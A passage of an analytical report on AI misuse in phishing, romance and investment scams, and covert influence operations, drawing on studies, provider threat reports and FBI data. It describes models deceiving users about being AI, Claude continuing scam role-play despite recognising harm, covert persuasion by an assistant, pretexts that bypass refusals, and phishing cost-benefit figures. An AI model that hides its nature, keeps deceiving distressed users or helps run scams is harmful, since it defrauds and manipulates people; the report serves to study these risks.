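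Heiding and colleagues present their result as an improvement on earlier models. In a previous experiment with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reported click rates of 30% to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules. The machine-written emails improved between the two experiments, but the click rate for human-written emails fell from at least 69% to 54%, which accounts for a good part of the narrowing gap.

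The evidence is more consistent for generic text. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in a large educational organisation, where recipients opened emails, clicked and entered data at similar rates whether a model or a person had written the text. According to Czybik and colleagues, that test involved 9,129 people, and their own two generic emails also performed about equally well. Models seem to write a mass phishing email roughly as well as a person does, so a criminal who already had a good template gains little from using one.

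Heiding and Lermen also tested machine-written phishing emails on older volunteers in 2025 and deceived 11% of them, about a fifth of the rate among their university volunteers, even though older people are often thought to be easy targets. Click rates depend so much on the recipients and what they expect that no single figure can describe how well AI phishing works. Comparisons between groups within one experiment are more useful.

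### What three cents of personalisation buys

The measured rates can replace some of the invented ones in the earlier formula, profit = N(r·q·V − r·h − c). Let N be the number of delivered emails and r the click rate. Let w = q·V − h be what an average click is worth to the criminal after any labour. The profit per email is then r·w − c. A model that personalises the emails raises r from 5.85% to 10.39% and adds 3 cents to c, so personalisation pays if

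w > 0.03 / (0.1039 − 0.0585) ≈ $0.66

Each additional click costs the criminal about 66 cents. Phishing for passwords involves little labour per click, because the same fake login page can serve every visitor. If one click in 1,000 eventually brings in $1,000, a click is worth a dollar, which is more than it costs, so personalisation is profitable.

Emails written by hand have a much higher click rate but take seven minutes each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that adds $2.33 to the cost of each email. The table below compares the profit from 100 delivered emails depending on how much a click is worth. It leaves out the cost of sending, which is roughly the same for all three.

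| Email | Clicks per 100 | Profit if a click is worth $0.50 | Profit if it is worth $5 | Profit if it is worth $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.9 | $3 | $29 | $176 |
| Personalised by models | 10.4 | $2 | $49 | $309 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2 | −$221 | −$112 | $494 |

Ordinary spam falls far below the low end of this range. The campaign of almost 350 million emails described earlier earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so its sender would have lost money by spending 3 cents on each one. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that spammers in Barracuda's collection used models for cheaper jobs such as correcting and rewording.

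Once a click is worth more than about $17, writing emails by hand becomes more profitable than using language models. A fraudster trying to divert a large company payment gains little by saving $2.33 on the email, which may be one reason machine-written text was much rarer in business email compromise than in spam. But a person can write only eight or nine such emails an hour, so a criminal who wants to reach thousands of people has to use a model, even if each email is less effective.

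The calculation assumes that everyone who clicks is equally likely to give something away, which no one has measured. It is also sensitive to the click rates. With the rates Heiding and colleagues reported, 54% against 12%, each additional click would cost only about 7 cents. Their own economic analysis found that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but a campaign that barely breaks even without automation can become 50 times as profitable and still earn very little.

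### Language models as email filters

Existing filters often fail to recognise a well-written phishing email from its text. Researchers at Teesside University tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 on three large email services. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let through 86% and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate machine-written emails as spam.

The same problem affects any filter that looks for signs of machine writing. Many honest people now have a chatbot write their emails, so signs that a model wrote a message are weak evidence of fraud. Filters can also use clues outside the text, such as the sender's record and where the links lead. After all, Barracuda's products had detected every email in the collection that Hao and colleagues studied.

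A language model can read an email and judge what the sender wants. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It recognised 97.25% of the phishing emails and did not flag any of the legitimate ones. It did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked only about the email's purpose.

A filter that stopped 97.25% of all phishing emails, generic and personalised alike, would raise the cost of an additional click from 66 cents to about $24. Many campaigns that personalisation makes profitable would then lose money.

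But the test was easier than real filtering. The researchers' own tool had produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, many of them with the same instructions, and some of the others came from public databases that the model may have seen in training. The 18 legitimate emails are also far too few to establish how often the model would block legitimate email. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18.

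False alarms matter because most email is legitimate. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing. A filter with the measured detection rate blocks about 970 of the 1,000 phishing emails. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 990 legitimate emails, so about half of the emails it blocks are legitimate. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, it would block almost 15,000 legitimate emails, and the company would have to switch it off.

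A filter's performance also depends on how a company sets it up. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran 220,000 tests in which 11 models handled email under ten sets of standing instructions. One model missed less than 1% of the phishing emails under some instructions and 97% under others.

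## Scams that depend on long conversations

In a romance or investment scam, the victim has to trust a stranger enough to send money, often several times. Winning that trust can take weeks of daily messages, whereas phishing for a password takes one careless click. Conversation is most of the work in romance and investment scams, so reducing that work should matter more there than in phishing.

### From first contact to repeat payment

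*Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes in detail how such scams operate, based on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly victims of human trafficking, and 30 were managers, money launderers and other senior or specialised people. They worked in scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where companies house hundreds of workers and punish those who miss their quotas.

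The first message may be a text supposedly sent to a wrong number or a note from a dating profile. Within a few conversations, the worker has to find out the target's age, job, family background and investing experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. Herley's argument about Nigerian emails implies that scammers will screen targets this way when conversations take a lot of labor. Workers move the remaining targets to an encrypted messaging app, out of sight of the platform where they met.

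Over the following weeks or months, the worker plays an attractive, successful person who takes an interest in the target's daily life. One survivor had played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask about the details. The worker gradually brings up investing, as advice from someone who has done well at it.

When the target seems ready, the worker hands the conversation to a senior scammer, who introduces a fake trading platform. One worker in Cambodia had heard that a copy of such a website cost a little over $200. The platform displays invented profits, and the scammers often allow a small withdrawal so that the victim will invest more. When the victim later tries to withdraw everything, the scammers claim there is a fee, a system error or a frozen account, and demand another payment.

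Scammers may target even victims who have given up. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a network that posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money lost to earlier scams. The supposed lawyers promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back, then demanded a 15% service fee, a deposit or a consultation fee in advance. They also produced confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from asking anyone else for help. A fake-lawyer scam has the same stages as a romance scam, but the target trusts the scammer sooner because they badly want the offer to be real.

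### What scam workers use language models for

From late 2024, the interviews for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* also covered AI use. All 34 insiders interviewed in this period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models because their bosses feared government surveillance. They mostly used ChatGPT by copying and pasting. A worker would paste in a rough draft to be rewritten in the style of an upper-class professional, a message to be translated into Arabic or Portuguese, or the chat so far to get the next reply.

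OpenAI's reports on the accounts it has banned describe the same habits. *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were for simple tasks such as translation. One network had ChatGPT invent life stories for fake investment experts, then pasted in messages from targets and asked for replies in the experts' voices. Another invited people to a WhatsApp group where half a dozen accounts, some confident and some less so, discussed their investments. The scammers had made up the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

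The February report also describes a more automated scam, which OpenAI called "Date Bait". The scammers advertised a high-end dating service to Indonesian men and chose keywords such as golf, yachts and fine dining to reach rich ones. The advertisement led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent each man to the messaging app Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT handled part of the conversation and automated software handled the rest. A "mentor" then pressed the man to complete increasingly expensive tasks, such as putting down a hotel deposit. The scammers called the final payment the "kill".

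Scam operations also used ChatGPT for administrative work. The Date Bait staff used it to analyse their accounts, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target. One user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as their occupation. The scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places.

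Some of the paperwork concerned people who may have been victims themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes the Cambodian network mentioned earlier, whose members posed as lovers, investment advisers and police officers. The network probably operated in or around Poipet. Its users kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. Some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts.

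The scams in these cases did not become steadily more automated. Date Bait was the most automated, but the Poipet network, which OpenAI described five months later, was still recruiting people to chat. In 2025 OpenAI concluded that most scammers were fitting AI into their existing methods. The insiders said scam operations kept human staff because trafficked labour still cost less than API access.

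This may change as models get cheaper, because much of the work suits them. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built trust with them, using scripted text messages. The insiders expected people to keep handling the last stage, where a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

### A dating network that ran mostly on Claude

The threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Anthropic's Claude models to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

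Users in the United States swiped through profiles, about three quarters of which belonged to Claude personas. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users had to buy coins to refill it. The studio instructed the personas to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and never reveal that they were automated. Other software faked likes and profile visitors, showed recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

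The other quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio recruited them as gig workers and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. They were there mainly to convince users that the apps were genuine. They barely had to write, because a smaller model from another developer suggested three replies and they tapped one. Unlike in the compounds, where people hold the conversations and a model improves their wording, a model held most of the conversations in this network, and people did what it could not, such as appearing live on camera.

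By a rough calculation, this can save the labour of more than 230 people. Someone who sent one message a minute for twelve hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks, so it would take that many people to send 2.36 million. The Myanmar division had slightly more, roughly 260, handling contact and trust. But the conversations were probably much shallower than those in a romance scam, since the messages come to at most 94 per user over the two weeks, or fewer than seven a day.

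The studio sold the conversation itself, a few coins at a time, rather than working for weeks toward a large payment as a romance scammer does, so it needed no skilled scammer for the final stage. Since users paid inside an app, it presumably needed no money mules either. The apps contained a browser that could send payments to outside processors, and the studio could hide this browser while Apple or Google reviewed the app.

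Anthropic did not report how much users spent. The 25,000 are people who talked to a persona, and some may never have bought a coin. Anthropic also presents its cases as the most notable it found, so the network is poor evidence of what a typical scam looks like.

### Why the messages looked like ordinary role-play

The studio's instructions to Claude looked much like those of legitimate companion and role-play apps, whose developers also give a model a character and tell it to stay in that role. A flirtatious reply is part of a fraud if the user has paid to meet a real person, but the same reply can be harmless in an app whose users know that a program wrote it. The false advertising and the sale of coins took place elsewhere in the app, so no single exchange contained evidence of either.

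In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. Some of these exchanges involved users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

Separate filters have the same difficulty. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three widely used moderation tools, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, on romance-baiting conversations, and none flagged any of the conversations. These filters mainly look for explicit harm, such as hate speech, harassment or illegal acts, but a scammer who is building trust sends friendly, supportive messages.

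Fraud is easier to see across a whole operation, for example when thousands of characters share the same instructions, so providers also look for suspicious patterns at the account level. The studio made this harder by getting access through resellers that rotated accounts.

### Can a model win as much trust as a person?

Saving labour helps a scammer little if people trust a model less than a human. To test whether they do, the same researchers had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was an AI system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The system added small typing errors, delayed its replies, went offline at night and restarted the conversation after a long silence. A one-sentence instruction was enough to make the underlying models hide that they were AI.

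At the end of the week, the volunteers gave the AI partner higher trust scores than the human partners, and the difference was statistically significant. Each partner had also asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

These percentages correspond to about ten people and four people, so they are imprecise. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have just preferred the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular duties. A scam worker with months of practice and a quota to meet might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending savings to a stranger.

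The experiment is more convincing on a narrower point, that a model can pass as a person for a week and that people enjoy its company. The volunteers sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called the experience "almost addictive", and another praised the partner as a very good listener. Unlike a scam worker, a model can be this attentive to thousands of people at once.

### Why tests of criminal advice find so little help

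These operations seem hard to reconcile with *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that models gave little useful help with three kinds of fraud.

For each crime, the institute's researchers wrote sets of 12 questions, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. The questioner admitted criminal intent in one version and gave an innocent reason, such as research for a security presentation, in the other. The researchers put the questions to 14 models in many configurations, for a total of 20,088 tests. GPT-4.1 graded how usable each response was on a scale from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task with minimal human direction).

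In 88.5% of the tests, the response scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored at least 4, meaning a criminal could use the material immediately. Two of the 14 models tested were open-weight models that had lost their safeguards through further training, and 22.5% of those two models' responses scored at least 4.

Giving an innocent reason for a request raised the average score by 0.86 points. It made the biggest difference for identity theft, where models almost always refused openly criminal questions. The stated purpose mattered less for romance scams and executive impersonation, because legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart in those cases.

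The grades are approximate. One model without safeguards scored 4 for its help with backstories for dating profiles, although it also advised the user to be "authentic and honest" and not to create a fake persona. The test could also understate how helpful models are. The questions were fixed in advance, so the questioner could not follow up on a promising answer, and the researchers tried only simple ways to bypass safeguards. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

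Even if the grades are right, they are compatible with 2.36 million messages in two weeks, because a scam compound needs labour more than information. It already has scripts, training courses and managers who know how to defraud people, but it needs someone to write to hundreds of targets every day in languages that its workers may not speak. A model may refuse to plan a romance scam but will readily translate a message that asks how someone slept, and the scammer may need hundreds of such translations a day.

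Safeguards limit the information scammers can get from a model more than the labour they can get from it. The models without safeguards produced criminal material far more readily, so refusal training probably holds back some beginners who have no script. It does much less to stop an organised group whose individual requests look innocent.

### What is known about victims' losses

Nobody has published reliable figures for what the victims of these networks lost. OpenAI's main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. By that evidence, Date Bait was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. The Poipet network may have had hundreds of targets, and its users mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and workers with quotas have a reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

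The best-known national figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about one million complaints in 2025, 22,364 mentioned AI. Reported losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | Total losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share of losses | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, complaints that mention AI |
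|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |

The AI shares almost certainly understate how often scammers use models. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the shares leave out victims who never suspected a chatbot. These complaints account for only 2% of romance losses and 7.3% of investment losses, yet all 34 insiders used ChatGPT every day. The insiders were not a random sample of scammers, but the FBI blames Southeast Asian crime groups that use forced labour for much of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud.

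The FBI's crime categories also add some uncertainty. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so a false romance that ends in a fake investment may be listed under romance or investment fraud. About two fifths of the complaints that mention AI do not appear in the FBI's breakdown by crime type.

But the $893 million is not an estimate of the losses AI caused. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund would qualify for the label even if people had written every message. When a scammer did use a model, the figure includes the whole loss, although the scammer might have taken most of it without one. The figure also cannot yet be compared over time, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

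Complaints that mention AI report almost twice the average loss, mostly because they involve a different mix of crimes. Investment scams cause large losses with or without AI, and they make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is 22% higher when the complaint mentions AI, while among romance scams it is 24% lower.

Losses to fake lawyers are even harder to count. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency recovery scams, with losses of $1.4 billion, but this sum may include what the victims had lost to earlier scammers.

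Language models also prevent some losses, which don't appear in complaint data. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The benefits may still not outweigh the harm, because someone may ask ChatGPT about a text message they would have ignored anyway, while a scammer's request may be part of a conversation that costs a victim thousands of dollars. The estimate also leaves out any scams that OpenAI didn't recognise.

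## Disinformation and covert political influence

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Its operators have to produce content, distribute it, get people to look at it and change some minds. Language models have made content much cheaper to produce, but they help far less with distributing it or getting people to look at it. They can be very persuasive, but mostly in long conversations, and few people have such conversations with propagandists.

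### What researchers expected in January 2023

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and other researchers at OpenAI, Georgetown University and Stanford forecast how language models would change propaganda. Many of their ideas came from a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. One of the critical unknowns they listed was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, which ChatGPT had settled by the time the paper appeared.

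Researchers expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, and more kinds of them, and to help firms that run campaigns for hire. They expected campaigns to grow and propagandists to write more convincingly for foreign cultures they knew poorly. Chatbots might also argue with people one at a time. Campaigns would be harder to find, because investigators often recognised them by identical posts pasted across many accounts, and a model can word every post differently.

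According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that the text influences. ChatGPT provided only the model and access to it. Goldstein and colleagues did not forecast how many people would change their minds.

The prediction about hired firms fits several cases that OpenAI has described since. OpenAI linked part of a campaign in Argentina to a for-hire operator in Pakistan, and another campaign to a private Chinese technology company that probably worked for provincial governments. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that resumed after OpenAI had exposed it a year earlier. But such firms existed before ChatGPT, and OpenAI sees only its own users, so these cases can't show that hired firms have become more important.

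The prediction about detection was at most partly right. Operators who use ChatGPT leave OpenAI a copy of their text, which its investigators can match word for word with posts online. Some operators tried to hide the machine's style by removing the long dashes that ChatGPT often uses, which left a garbled sentence in one article on a Ghanaian website. Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no such copy. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement wrote that police teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

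### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The clearest evidence on how generative AI affects the production of disinformation comes from a propaganda site with ties to Russia. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it began using generative AI. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

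The site therefore published more without losing quality. This supports the forecast of larger campaigns but not of more convincing text, although the site's staff may already have written well enough. Wack and colleagues studied only one site, and its owners could also have expanded for other reasons, such as a bigger budget.

More recently, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles, and Iranian state propagandists used it to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, now writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

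### Why one post had 57 views and another over 150,000

One of OpenAI's cases from February 2026 comes close to a natural experiment on distribution. A user whose work fed Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six accounts on X each posted one. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the fact that a model had written the text.

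A model can't supply those followers. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for interfering in African elections. The proposal included a network of local agents and large public events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and the writing would presumably have been a small part of that.

Chinese law enforcement has tried to make up for weak accounts by running many of them. The user who mentioned DeepSeek described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. By that user's count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. These figures come from a status report whose writers had reason to make the work look successful.

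ChatGPT refused to help a user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, using the same themes. OpenAI found YouTube videos from it with at most four views each and a cartoon with 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### Which operations spread

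OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale from 1 to 6, where 1 means activity that stays on one platform and reaches no one outside its own network. Three more OpenAI reports add to the February cases: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) appeared in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) in October. The October report covers one Russian and one Iranian operation, and the ratings for both come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

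| Operation, and month of OpenAI's report | Probable origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, February | Several countries, including Pakistan | Articles and comments | Under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| Criticism of the West for African readers, February | Russia | Articles and posts | At most about 3,000 followers per Facebook page, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
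| Content for Rybar and other accounts, February | Russia | Posts and comments | Large followings, but no pickup by mainstream media | High 3 |
| Two campaigns against US technology policy, June | China | Comments and cartoons | Little or no response | 1 |
| Self-styled research institute, August | Russia | Posts promoting its website | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |
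| Front research centre in Latin America, October | Russia | Internal reports | Press coverage and a politician's response | 5 |
| Articles by fake journalists, October | Iran | Polishing articles and pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Comments by the same Iranian operators, October | Iran | Batches of comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The operations with the highest ratings got other people to publish their material. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own comparison, placing false stories in established media also seemed to reach a wider audience than posting from fake accounts. The scale itself partly explains the high ratings, because a story that enters mainstream media qualifies for a 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a tweet with 150,000 views can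 belong to an operation rated 3. The ratings measure how far a story travelled from its source, not how many people believed it.

The Iranian case is the best evidence that a model helped propaganda spread. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long English articles and write the pitches. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one of the outlets that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher at Clemson University and a co-author of the study of the Russian site, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. A language model can fix the clumsy English that would lead an editor to reject an article. But some of the outlets did little screening to begin with. One of the fake journalists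 posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can register and staff do not review posts before publication.

The Russian operation in Latin America reached further but relied less on AI. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event at one school. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning entry for people who professed support for Bandera. The hoax did not require a language model, since it needed only a fake email address and a good knowledge of Polish resentments.

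The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The staff of their research centre apparently believed that the centre was genuine and wrote much of its published work themselves.

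The June cases are more typical of attempts to influence opinion through fake accounts. In one, Chinese operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often with links to real news stories. In the other, they posted cartoons about American tariffs. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting campaigns against them. However, it gave both operations the lowest rating and found no sign that they had shifted opinion.

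An operation meant to silence someone can do harm even with low reach, because it only has to reach the victim or a platform's complaints system. In 2023, Chinese operators spread fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then to have filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by November 2025.

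### Persuasion in paid conversations

Participants in persuasion experiments are already paying attention, which most of these operations failed to get people to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, who argued for the policy, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

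The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves. They were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people toward its position, compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The figure for AI is an average from the first two experiments.

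| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI system and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still outperformed them. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

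Volume seems to matter because it leaves room for more factual claims. The AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 in a slowed one, and across all the groups, people were persuaded more where it made more claims. False claims had about the same association with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when the AI system was making false claims. A propagandist willing to lie would therefore lose little persuasiveness by doing so, at least within a single conversation.

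In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. So the AI system's advantage over canvassers applies to small sums of real money as well as survey answers.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer measurable. After about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

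### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

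One group had an ordinary assistant. Another had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

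| | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect on attitudes was only just statistically significant, and the one-point shift in support could be due to chance. The open conversation had about ten times the effect.

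The covert assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. They were also paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

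Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The sentences that named basic income also totaled only 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments but did not change their minds more.

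The timing of the measurements probably widened the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas weeks may have passed between a covert remark and the measurement of its effect. In a separate test with the same participants, an assistant that praised social media in a conversation on that subject moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still have been several times that of the covert campaign.

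Users with the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully might persuade more users but would presumably also lose more. However, Velez and colleagues used only written instructions, while a determined company could train a model to persuade. The researchers expect smaller effects on subjects where people already have firm views.

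### Why success in a conversation does not carry over to a post

A foreign propagandist is in a weaker position to persuade people than the covert assistant. The assistant's users opened it several times a week, while most fake accounts have no audience. A post is also much shorter than a conversation, and it can't answer objections or add 37 claims.

Replacing an ordinary person with an AI system roughly tripled the shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, from 4.7 points to 13.9, whereas moving a Rybar tweet from an unpopular account to a popular one multiplied its views by more than 2,600. If all 57 views of the least popular tweet came from different people, each as persuadable as the participants in the open conversation about basic income, the propagandist would gain 12 supporters. The real number is surely lower, because reading a tweet takes a few seconds and the supporters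 in the experiment came from a long exchange.

Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note, in discussing their own results, that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness and that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that people were exaggerating the danger of misinformation from generative AI. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them, and the heaviest consumers were a small group who sought them out. If demand and attention limit how much misinformation people consume, adding to the supply would make little difference.

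Sceptics also doubted that better or more personal content would make propaganda much more effective. Propagandists could already write plausible text, and they often succeeded with cruder material, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Personalised messages require data about people and a way to reach them, and earlier research had found that targeting adds little to a message's effect.

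The argument about supply has held up well. A unit that makes 50,000 posts and gets a substantial response to fewer than 150 of them is not short of text. The argument about quality now looks weaker, because fluent English helped Iranian operators get past editors and AI systems have beaten champion debaters. Felix Simon seems to have adjusted his view. In the title of a September 2026 article that Velez and colleagues cite, he called AI "a worryingly-good persuader", although he still advised against panic.

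The reply with the most evidence is that a chatbot can persuade people one at a time, so no single text needs a large audience. Chatbots' ability to persuade people, at least for a while, is well established, but their reach is not. The dating network that ran mostly on Claude shows that a hidden operator can find people to talk to. But its users had installed an app because they wanted company, and few people want a political argument with a stranger. A propagandist could build friendships first and bring up politics later, as romance scammers do with investments, though the covert assistant's results suggest that a few passing remarks would not be enough.

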